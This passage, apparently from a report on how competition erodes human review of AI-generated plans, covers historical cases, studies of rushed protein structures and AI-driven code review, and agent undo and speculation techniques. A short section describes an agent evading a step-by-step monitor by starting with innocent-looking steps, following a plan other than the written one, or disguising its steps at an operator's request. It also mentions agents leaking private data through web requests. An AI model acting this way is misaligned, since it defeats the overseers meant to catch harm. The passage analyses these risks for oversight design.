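The alternative, an air strike, was also dangerous. According to the National Security Archive, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric noted on 18 October that it would require further attacks to stop the Soviets replacing the missiles. Several advisers expected an invasion to follow, which would have caused 18,500 American casualties in ten days even without nuclear explosions, according to Pentagon documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). American intelligence had also detected a launcher in Cuba that could fire short-range nuclear weapons.

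The missiles left Cuba and no war followed, but this doesn't prove that the pauses worked. Nobody knows what a strike would have done, and if war had come during the quarantine, historians might now say that Kennedy had given the Soviets time to finish the missile sites. The settlement also involved removing American missiles from Turkey, so the quarantine doesn't deserve all the credit. The crisis shows that pausing in public need not be fatal even when the other side is using the time, but one case can't establish how often that is true.

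The Cuban missile crisis differs from most AI-generated plans because Kennedy wanted the Soviets to see the quarantine and back down, while a company building a factory usually hopes that its rivals will not respond at all. The order of events is more applicable to these plans. The Americans reviewed the evidence while their response was still secret, then made a reversible first public move and put off the irreversible one.

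### Small steps that reassure

Visible steps can also reassure a rival who fears the worst. Suppose the factory's neighbours think there is a 50% chance that it will be a toxic chemical works. If each step they see is four times as likely for a harmless factory as for a chemical works, their estimate falls to 20% after one step and 6% after two. The operator of a harmless factory therefore wants its steps to be seen.

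Small steps are especially useful when either side could cheat. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who do not know whether they can trust each other. They jointly decide how much is at stake, starting with little and raising it as they learn about each other, and either can betray the other at any time. In his later *Starting Small and Commitment*, trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first, and untrustworthy ones reveal themselves quickly. A grant abstract on Grantome gives the example of treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, which usually proceed in phases because a country that carried out a huge agreement all at once would face disaster if the other side cheated.

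The stakes must rise slowly enough that a cheat prefers to cheat early. Suppose a dishonest partner can take everything at stake once, and values a gain one step later at 90% of the same gain now. It will wait if the next stake is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the present one. It therefore takes 22 increases to raise the stakes from 10 to 100 without giving it a reason to wait. If it values a gain one step later at only 50%, perhaps because the deal might fall through, the stakes can double each time and reach 100 in four increases. A cheat that also profits from cooperating in the meantime has more reason to wait.

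For treaties, Axelrod mentions another solution, keeping the stakes about equal at every stage so that neither side is ever tempted to break the agreement. Most plans can't be divided that evenly. A factory's foundations, for example, cost far more than its test plots. Neither approach helps much against an AI planner that saves its harmful step for the end.

Secrecy also deprives rivals of reassurance. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how a small initial risk of attack might grow when each side worries that the other will attack out of fear. A country that hides harmless preparations gives its neighbour a reason to strike first, and once the country realises this, it has a reason to strike first too. Companies rarely face anything so severe, but a company that suspects a rival of working on a secret project may rush out its own product.

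### Secrecy against oversight

The methods that hide a plan from rivals can also hide it from the people who are supposed to check it. A monitor that sees an AI agent's actions one at a time is in the same position as the rival in the table. If the agent begins with steps that have many innocent purposes, the monitor's suspicion rises from 5% to only 46% after three steps, and passes 50% only when the harm has already occurred.

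The main advantage a reviewer can have over a rival is seeing the whole plan, and so not having to guess its purpose. The reviewer loses this advantage if the agent is following a different plan from the written one. This is harder to detect when an operator has told the agent to disguise its steps, because the operator has then asked for a misleading record.

The running example shows roughly when secrecy is worth losing outside review. Suppose outside reviewers would find 80% of flaws but might alert a rival, who would then take the whole prize. The operator's own staff would find only 20%, with no risk of exposure. If the chance of losing the prize through exposure is q, outside review is worth 64.8 − 84.8q and internal review is worth 31.2, so the operator should accept outside review as long as q is below about 40%.

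An operator has much less reason to accept outside review if it bears only 100 of the 300 that a flawed plan loses. The outside review is then worth 72.8 − 92.8q to the operator and the internal one 63.2, so it prefers secrecy once q is above about 10%. The people who would bear the other 200 cannot object, because they don't know about the plan.

The obvious compromise is a confidential review, in which outsiders see the plan and its results but promise not to disclose them. If they find 60% of flaws, the review is worth 53.6 without leaks, and it is worth more than the internal review as long as the chance that a leak makes the operator lose the prize is below 30%. These detection rates are again invented, but a confidential review plausibly finds fewer flaws than an open one because fewer people with relevant knowledge can take part.

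Governments have the same problem with AI development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which openly races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, invites sabotage. Their example is a large American project in the desert, which rivals could easily see by satellite and attack before it was finished. Hiding such a project might not help, because it could give rivals more time to respond. Hendrycks and his colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

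The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on analogies with nuclear deterrence and concerns a project that a rival state might see as a threat to its survival. Few AI-generated plans come near that. The paper also partly supports openness, because inspections could show rivals that a data centre only runs ordinary AI services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace only if AI projects remain highly visible. They probably are now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

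Human inspectors might learn a project's secrets and leak them. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI system could instead examine the project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complies with agreed limits. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

For staged execution, such an inspector could examine each stage and release only a decision to continue or stop. This would protect the plan from rivals, but everyone else would have to trust the decision without seeing the evidence. The operator might show the inspector only selected results, or carry out part of the plan somewhere the inspector never visits. Publishing the evidence after the last stage would let others check the inspector's record before relying on that inspector again, but it would come too late to affect the current plan.

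## How review pauses shrink in practice

Rivals, deadlines and the risk of exposure all give an operator reasons to shorten its review pauses. It can usually save time without removing reviews from the schedule, by reading the results sooner, having a program read them, or starting the next stage before the reviewers finish.

### Six ways to lose a pause

In the running example, a review that finds 80% of flaws is worth 44.8, and stopping right after it loses 20. The table shows how much of the review's value remains under six common changes. When the next stage is already complete, stopping loses 170, as it did late in the four-stage plan.

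| What happens to the pause | Feedback lost | Value of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| The operator skips it | Everything until the plan has ended | 0 |
| The operator shortens it, and half of the flaws it would have found appear too late | Slow effects | 22.4 |
| An automated checker replaces the reviewers and finds 20% of flaws | Problems nobody told the checker to look for | 11.2 |
| The review takes place after the next stage | Warnings early enough to prevent that stage | 20.8 |
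| The operator merges the first two stages | The separate result of each stage | 20.8 |
| The reviewers cannot stop the plan | None, but nobody acts on it | 0 |

If a surveyor at the factory site measures the test plots after two weeks instead of six, the measurements will be accurate, but soil that settles slowly will look sound. A program that only compares the settlement with a limit will miss a crack that opens beside the plots. If the contractor treats the soil and pours the concrete before anyone measures, the engineers won't know whether the treatment or the concrete caused a later fault.

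An automated checker may find more flaws than an overworked engineer does, because it reads every result and doesn't get tired. But it tends to miss the same kinds of flaw every time, and it may share the planner's blind spots.

When reviewers cannot stop the plan, the operator still learns something it can use for its next factory. But the review only delays the current factory, and the risk that a rival acts first is as high as it would be during a review that could stop the plan.

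Only a skipped pause is easy to notice from outside. After any of the other five changes, a log would still record that a review took place. Counting reviews therefore understates how much checking an operator has given up, so a good study also needs to measure what the reviews find or how good the finished work is.

### Rushed protein structures

Structural biology has such a measure. Hill and Stein (2025, *Race to the Bottom*) used the same protein archive as in their study of scooped teams to ask whether the fear of losing a race makes the work worse. Structural biologists improve their crystals, collect data and adjust their models of the protein until they think the models are good enough. They have no formal review pause, but they repeatedly choose between checking more and publishing.

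In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see the other's progress. Each decides how much to spend on getting started and then how long to work. The project's quality rises with the time spent on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. A finished project's value is its quality multiplied by its potential, which is how important the answer is. Whoever finishes first gets more of the credit.

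In equilibrium, each scientist stops when a further year of work, at the current pace of improvement, would raise quality by a proportion of only

r + g(1 − s) / (Δ × [2 − g(1 − s)]).

Here r is the yearly rate at which delay reduces the value of any result, and g is the chance that a rival has started the same project. Whoever finishes second gets a share s of what the first would get for the same work, and the two start at most Δ years apart. The first term measures ordinary impatience, and the second measures the danger of being overtaken.

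Suppose a project reaches 63% of its possible quality after one year and 86% after two, r is 10%, and Δ is one year.

| Rival | Time spent | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 91% |
| Certain, and second place gets 79% of the credit | 1.7 years | 82% |
| 50% likely, and second place gets nothing | 1.2 years | 70% |
| Certain, and second place gets nothing | 0.6 years | 48% |

The 79% is the share of citations that Hill and Stein measured for scooped papers, and the other inputs are invented.

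Hill and Stein predict that scientists will do their worst work on the most important questions, because those questions attract more rivals. More people will invest in starting a valuable project, and the competition makes each scientist hurry. Importance has no direct effect on how fast a scientist works, since a project's potential does not appear in the formula.

To test this, Hill and Stein had to measure each structure's importance without using the result. They predicted its citations from facts known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rankings. They counted a structure as competitive if two teams had worked on it at the same time, and measured completion time from data collection to deposit. For quality, they combined three technical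 scores that the archive itself calculates or verifies, so scientists cannot inflate them.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th, using 16,215 deposits from universities and companies. Races were about 60% more common for the high-potential structures, at roughly 10% compared with 6%. Scientists took about 1.8 years to finish a low-potential structure and two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, equivalent to a drop from the middle of a ranking to the bottom quarter.

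Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to work out, and the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. Among structures from the same lead scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Hill and Stein also compared these laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. If quality fell with a protein's importance only because important proteins are harder to map, it should fall just as fast in these groups. It fell more slowly. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by about four months. On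 the least important proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did equally good work.

The structural-genomics groups also took about a year less on average, partly because they often deposit a structure without writing a paper. Completion time in this study therefore includes a lot of writing time, so it is a poor guide to how long anyone spent checking.

One result fits the theory less well. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were only 0.02 standard deviations worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Hill and Stein argue that an actual race is a noisy measure of the threat scientists perceive. This is reasonable because a scientist can't react to a rival she doesn't know about, and, as we saw, these scientists greatly overestimate their chance of being scooped. But it also means the link between competition and quality rests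 on indirect comparisons.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Respondents also said which of six checks they would do before submitting, such as repeating the key experiment or reviewing the computer code. A likely rival lowered their score on this list by 3.4%, and by 5% to 10% for the checks that required further experiments. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

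These scientists would cut their time by a third but still carry out almost every check on the list, so they would mostly shorten checks rather than skip them. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, in which case 3.4% is too low. *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, reports that the editors of the journal *eLife* wrote in 2017 that many of them knew researchers who had rushed into print without all the necessary controls.

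Other scientists later deposited new structures of the same proteins, and the best of these closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment. In their example, a scientist can spend a year on a good structure or rush out a rough one in six months. If she rushes, someone else must spend a full year to reach the quality she could have had, so the work takes 18 months in all. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these improved structures have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. With a wider range of costs per structure, the estimate is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

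This estimate covers only the cost of research. It does not subtract what others gained from having a rough structure months earlier. It also excludes any delay to new medicines, although about 35% of the structures from universities and companies were not detailed enough for designing drugs. Finally, it assumes that without a race, everyone would work as the structural-genomics groups do.

The most useful finding for AI-generated plans is that the erosion was worst where the prize was largest. An operator might be careful with a dozen routine plans and rush the one that matters most. The repairs apply less well to plans, because a second team can solve a protein again at about the original cost, but nobody can recover the 300 that a flawed plan loses in the running example.

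### A company that doubled its output

Software teams routinely pause for review. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues can examine it before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this pause at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for the coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

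The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, and reviewing had changed as well.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
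| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of these silent approvals may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but it is hard to see how reviewers would have found time for twice as many careful readings.

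If each reviewer comments on a fixed number of pull requests, the share with comments should fall in the ratio of 1.5 to 3.1, from 39% to 19%. It fell to 21%, close to that estimate. The company's reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, and they did not become lazier. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

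Human review eroded in several ways at once. Automated review took over part of the work, and some changes skipped human review. Pull requests also grew, so each remaining review covered more code, which is a mild version of merging stages. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

This did not make careful review faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed the review queue.

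It is less clear that the target caused the erosion. He and colleagues found that output changed little when the officer announced the target. Output rose when each developer started using the AI tools, and kept rising as they used them more. The researchers had no comparable company without a target, and they describe the trends in reviewing without estimating their cause. The study also doesn't measure pressure from competitors. It gives much stronger support to the claim that AI can produce work faster than people can check it than to the claim that ambition makes people careless.

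Conditions at the company also suited AI unusually well, with unlimited tools and many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain in output was small and statistically uncertain, so reviewers at a company with mostly old code might face less pressure.

### What merge and revert rates miss

Code quality did not visibly collapse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

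The merge rate is a weak measure because the reviewers determine it. If they approved everything, it would rise to 100% however bad the code was. The drop to 85% could mean either that reviewers rejected more poor work or that developers abandoned more AI drafts.

Reverts at least reflect what happened after the merge, but a flawed change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo it. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 proposed changes have a serious flaw. Developers soon revert one in ten of the flawed changes that pass review, plus ten sound changes for other reasons. If review finds 80% of the flaws, ten flawed changes get through and there are 11 reverts. If it finds only 20%, 40 get through and there are 14 reverts. The revert rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.4%, even though four times as many flaws reach customers.

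Developers can also repair a fault with a further change instead of a revert. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found no meaningful sign that the author of an AI-written change was unusually likely to submit a fix, rather than a new feature, to the same repository in the following week. This test misses faults that colleagues repaired or that took more than a week to appear. The evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality fairly well, but it is of little use for detecting slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to understand each year.

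Even if the company lost nothing, its experience would not show that other operators can safely do the same. Most code is easy to undo, so suppose a flawed change loses only 30 and catching it beforehand still costs 20. With the same 20% chance of a flaw, the good review is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6, which a short delay could easily outweigh. The same review is worth 44.8 when a flawed plan loses 300. An operator who learns from working on software that reviews hardly matter could carry that lesson over to plans where they matter a great deal. Reviews also matter a great deal for some software, such as code that could leak customers' data.

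*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor produced code faster in the short term but had more complex code in the long term. Other research that He and colleagues review found that open-source projects accept pull requests from AI agents less often than those from people, but merge the accepted ones faster. At the company, AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as others but took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

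One possible reason is that open-source maintainers can close a stranger's pull request and move on, while company reviewers are judging a colleague who is working towards the same target. But the tools, the code and the ways of identifying AI-written changes also differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that this is the cause. On quality, however, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), which He and colleagues also cite, found that code written with AI help was no harder to maintain when other developers later had to extend it.

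### Companies that want human approval back

If competition only ever wore pauses away, operators would not reintroduce them. Some say they intend to. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, in which the share in her title fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. (A production change alters the live system that customers use.)

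Both figures count companies that already allow some of these changes based on automated tests alone, as well as companies preparing to do so within a year. In August, 32% of the companies that use autonomous agents already allowed this for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were preparing to. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Much of the shift may therefore concern plans, which a company can drop without changing its current practice.

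The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these samples were self-selected. Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August group included more people with the final say over buying AI. Among those decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%, so the different mix does not explain the whole drop. Still, engineering plans rarely change this much in a month, and it would take a third survey to tell a trend from a fluctuation.

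The survey does not establish why attitudes changed, but it suggests a plausible reason. Of the respondents whose companies test their AI systems before release, 61% knew of at least one system in the past year that had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Such a failure shows an operator directly that its automated reviews miss things, which the merge and revert rates at He and colleagues' company could hardly show.

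Companies kept using automated checks, and use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. They apparently want the program's findings but want a person to make the decision, which is sensible as long as that person has time to look. There is less evidence that reviewers will have that time. The share of respondents who named human review as the area where their reliability spending would grow most was 31% in July and 30% in August. If more companies require human approval without hiring or freeing up more reviewers, reviewers may simply approve without comment at many of the restored pauses.

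### When erosion is predictable

Review pauses are most likely to shrink when the operator is rewarded for finishing and bears few of the consequences of a flaw. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry more as the gap in rewards between first and second place widens, and their data show the greatest loss of quality on the most sought-after proteins. Several journals have responded by promising to publish recently scooped work, according to SIEPR, which makes second place worth more. Inside a company, a target can have a similar effect to a rival if it counts finished stages regardless of how well anyone checked them. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, whether or not a human had read the changes.

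Reviewer capacity is easier to predict than motives. When work grows faster than the time people have to review it, the average attention per stage must fall, even if everyone is conscientious. If AI produced ten times as many completed stages and the number of reviewers stayed the same, a 39% share of stages with written comments would drop to about 4%. The remaining reviews would also look more wasteful, since in the earlier example, skipping them made the ten-times-faster plan six times as fast. An operator can anticipate this and either add reviewers or decide in advance which stages will go without review, rather than leave the choice to whoever is busiest that day.

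Erosion also lasts longer when the harm is hard to see. An operator that stops reviewing its plans will often see no failures at first. If each plan has a 20% chance of a flaw, five in a row will be sound 33% of the time, and after five successes the abandoned reviews look like a waste of time. If the flaws take years to appear, or harm other people, even a long run of apparent successes is weak evidence that the plans were sound. Visible failures should have the opposite effect, and the VentureBeat survey is consistent with that. Hill and Stein's data can't show whether publishing quality scores would have slowed the rush, because most of their structures date from before 2013, when the archive began to require an automatic quality report with each deposit.

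These conditions make erosion a reasonable forecast for AI-generated plans, but none of these studies examined people deciding whether to pause such a plan before an irreversible step. Hill and Stein varied competition in a survey, where hurrying had no consequences for the respondents. The study by He and colleagues covered real reviews, but the work was mostly reversible and competition was not measured. A stronger test would give similar teams the same AI-generated plans, plant known flaws in some of them, and randomly vary whether each team has a rival and how many reviewers it has. Counting the planted flaws that reviewers miss would measure the detection rate directly, including in teams that still hold every review on schedule.

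## Keeping feedback while losing less time

An operator under pressure can lose less time to review pauses without dropping them altogether. It can reorder the steps so that it needs fewer reviews, let work continue while reviewers study the results, decide in advance how to respond to those results, or try the plan on a small share of cases.

### Cheap and reversible steps first

The four-stage plan starts with two cheap stages that are easy to undo and ends with two expensive ones. Suppose the planner had instead put an expensive stage second, and each review still found the same share of flaws.

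| Cost of each stage if the plan is flawed | Reviews | Total time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 130, 130 | One, before the third stage | 14 days | 61.6 |
| 20, 130, 20, 130 | One, before the third stage | 14 days | 44.0 |
| 20, 130, 20, 130 | All three | 18 days | 53.7 |

The well-ordered plan with one review is worth more than the badly ordered plan with three, and it takes four days less.

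If several steps could each show that a plan won't work, the operator should start with the one that has the highest chance of doing so per unit of cost. Suppose a soil test costs 20 and has a 10% chance of ending the project, while a prototype machine costs 130 and has a 20% chance. Starting with the soil test costs 20 + 0.9 × 130 = 137 on average. Starting with the machine costs 130 + 0.8 × 20 = 146, even though the machine is more likely to expose a problem.

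Ordering steps this way requires knowing which ones the operator can undo. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an AI agent's actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Some can be reversed exactly, such as creating a file. For others the agent can only compensate, as when it cancels a ticket for a fee. The rest, such as settling a payment, have no remedy. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility" and suggest deferring irreversible steps. Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the classification is the useful part.

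The study also tested what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. Going back only to the first conflicting step gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. But the tools were simulated and correctly labelled, so the agents never had to work out which steps they could undo.

Labelling real tools is harder. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the highest, for effects such as sending a message to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

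According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it has permission to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a saved copy can destroy work someone else has done since. In one of their tests, deleting a table an agent had created made a database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row another user had added.

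A step's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it through the page request. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule that takes earlier actions into account to recorded runs. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which required approval only for actions that change something, would have caught 18. The first rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

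Reordering has limits because some steps depend on others. Nobody can install machinery before there is a floor to put it on. Doing a cheap step early doesn't help if it can't expose the flaw that matters, and the most informative early step may also reveal the plan to competitors.

### Letting work continue during the review

Suppose a review takes 2 days. An operator that always waits for it loses 2 days every time. If the operator instead starts the next stage during the review, it loses time only when the reviewers object. It then discards 2 days of work and spends, say, 5 more days undoing it. If the reviewers object 10% of the time, the expected delay is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 days.

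The advantage ends when the chance of an objection exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. For a review of length R and an undo time of U, the limit is R/(R + U). If undoing took 18 days instead of 5, waiting would be quicker on average when the chance of an objection exceeded 10%.

Nine plans in ten lose no time and the tenth loses a week, so the loss on any one plan differs widely from the average. An operator with four spare days before a deadline would always meet it by waiting but miss it one time in ten by going ahead.

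The expected delay also looks shorter when reviewers miss more flaws. In the running example, reviewers who find 80% of flaws object to 16% of plans, for an expected delay of 1.12 days. Reviewers who find only 20% object to 4% of plans, and the delay drops to 0.28 days. If the reviewers who find 80% of flaws also wrongly stop 10% of sound plans, they object to 24% of plans and the delay rises to 1.68 days, barely better than waiting.

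Undoing work costs money as well as time. If the next stage adds 20 to the cost of stopping, running it during the good review lowers the plan's expected value by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2. A two-day pause loses more than that if rivals arrive more often than about once every 52 days. But if the next stage raises the cost of stopping from 20 to 170, running it early lowers the expected value by 24, which is worthwhile only if rivals arrive more often than once every six days. Starting an irreversible stage early is therefore a poor choice unless the race is extremely close.

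In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach for AI agents because people often find it much easier to judge what an agent has done than what it plans to do. Their software lets the agent act first and then lets the user undo the action. When an action can't be undone, the software limits the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

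### How well AI agents undo their work

The example so far assumes that the undo always works. If it failed one time in five, and each failure led to the full loss of 300, running the cheap stage early would lower the expected value by a further 0.16 × 0.2 × 260 = 8.3. The reliability of the undo can therefore matter more than the loss from wasted work.

Recent results for files are encouraging. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) regularly saved an agent's working memory and files, so that an agent that got stuck could return to an earlier point with notes on what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of the model GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. When agents resumed 50 failed runs, those that could rewind finished 30% of them, compared with 8% for those that carried on without rewinding.

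Restoring only the agent's memory gave a success rate of 43.9%, worse than not going back at all. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, slightly better than not going back. Restoring both but leaving out the notes gave 51.2%. The agents had unusual help in noticing their mistakes, because a checker told them after each submission the first requirement they had failed. The system cannot undo anything outside the agent's workspace, such as a request to another company's server.

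Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a program approve each action before the agent took it. With GPT-5.4, this did markedly worse than letting the agent carry on. But the program checked for unsafe actions, not mistakes in the work, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a careful review of a plan would do.

An agent acting outside its own workspace may not know what there is to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common network fault in which an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases that they could otherwise complete. Agents that tried again repeated the action in 53.3% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. One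 remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server ignores repeats. This worked every time on the three services that supported it, but most services in the test did not support it, and the test included only 12 tasks.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines early execution with waiting. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car at once because it can cancel them, but the software holds back the confirmation email until every booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

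In a test of 30 customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, the software completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects behind. Most alternatives managed between 0% and 7%, although one that restored saved states did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test, the software blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This protection depends on developers labelling irreversible actions correctly. Cancelling a booking also doesn't keep it secret, because the hotel has already seen it.

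### Working ahead on a guess

Speculative execution, a technique from computer processors, means predicting what work will be needed next, starting it early, and discarding it if the prediction was wrong. The technique suits reviews because their most likely result is permission to continue.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, measured the savings in chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player was thinking, a faster setting of the same model guessed its move, and the other player started to work out replies. With three guesses per move, one of them was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. For a long task, their model predicts that the share of time saved is

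p/(1 + p) × a/(a + b),

where p is the chance that a guess is right, and a and b are the speeds of the guesser and of the real step. Even perfect, instant guesses save only 50%, because the system works just one step ahead and so at best finishes two steps in the time of one. At the accuracy measured in chess, the ceiling is 35%. The actual saving was lower partly because guessing takes time, and partly because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought anyway.

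Predictions of an agent's actions get much less accurate further ahead. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSpec*, found that a system's predictions exactly matched a coding agent's next action 20.9% of the time, its next three actions 2.4% of the time, and its next five 1.2% of the time. Their method runs slow actions the agent is likely to take early, in isolated copies of its environment, rather than predicting the whole sequence. It keeps a result only if the agent then takes that action from the same starting state. In replays of recorded runs, this saved between 11.8% and 32.5% of the time on average, and it saved most when the model was fast.

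A reviewer's approval is easier to predict than an agent's next command. If reviewers object to 10% of stages, they will approve five in a row 59% of the time, so an operator that runs five stages ahead of its reviewers has a 41% chance of having to throw work away.

Ye and colleagues limit speculation to actions that the system can reverse, and *AOSpec* excludes effects that it can't isolate. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to assistants that start working while the user is still speaking. These assistants run read-only tools early but wait for the complete request before running tools that change something. With commercial models, they were 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast and slightly less accurate.

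An agent waiting for approval of an irreversible step can work on something else in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact request, sends it to the approver, and lets the agent move on to other tasks. Once the request is approved, the system carries it out unchanged. This works without a way to undo the step, but it helps only if the agent has other useful work to do. The saved request may also contain prices or assumptions that went out of date during the wait.

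All these experiments save seconds or minutes in digital tasks. The formula for the expected delay also applies to a review that lasts days, but the measured percentages don't, because they depend on how predictable the tasks were and how easily a computer can copy its state.

### Decisions made before the clock starts

Much of a review is deciding what a result means and how to respond, and an operator can do some of this before execution begins. The factory's engineers might agree that the builders will pour the concrete if the test plots settle by less than 2 centimetres, treat the soil again if they settle by 2 to 4 centimetres, and stop work if they settle by more. Reviewers approve all three branches in advance, including the details of the second treatment, so choosing between them takes only minutes once the surveyor reports.

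In the four-stage plan, this could save up to six days of reviews once the window opens. The engineers may well spend longer than that writing the rules, but they can do it beforehand. The method is much less useful against a rival who has already started, because preparation time then counts too.

The number of branches can also become unmanageable. A plan with three reviews has 27 possible paths if each review has three possible results, and 125 if each has five. Most operators would therefore write general stopping rules instead of planning every path. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success falls below a set level, if the next action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. Operators can apply the last two conditions with a list of irreversible actions and a running total of costs. The first is weaker,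 because an agent that overestimates its own chance of success may never ask.

Rules can also control when the next review takes place. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewing program decides whether an agent should continue or go back, and how urgent the next review is. An agent that is making progress gets a longer run, while one that has stopped learning gets another review soon. Other systems leave less to judgement. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, that divides its repairs into small steps and keeps or reverses each one based on a single measure of severity.

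No set of rules covers a result that nobody foresaw. If the result is obviously strange, such as a crack opening beside the test plots, a default rule to stop and call the reviewers is enough. If this happens at 10% of reviews and each stop takes two days, the average delay is only 0.2 days per review. The greater danger is a result that fits one of the branches for the wrong reason. The plots might settle by only 1 centimetre because the weather was unusually dry, and the builders would follow the rule and pour the concrete. An engineer who was free to ask questions might have thought of the weather.

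Suppose for this reason the rules find 60% of flaws where a full review would find 80%. In the running example, the rules are then worth 33.6, compared with 44.8 for a full review. Giving up the difference of 11.2 to avoid a two-day pause makes sense only if rivals arrive more often than about once every two weeks.

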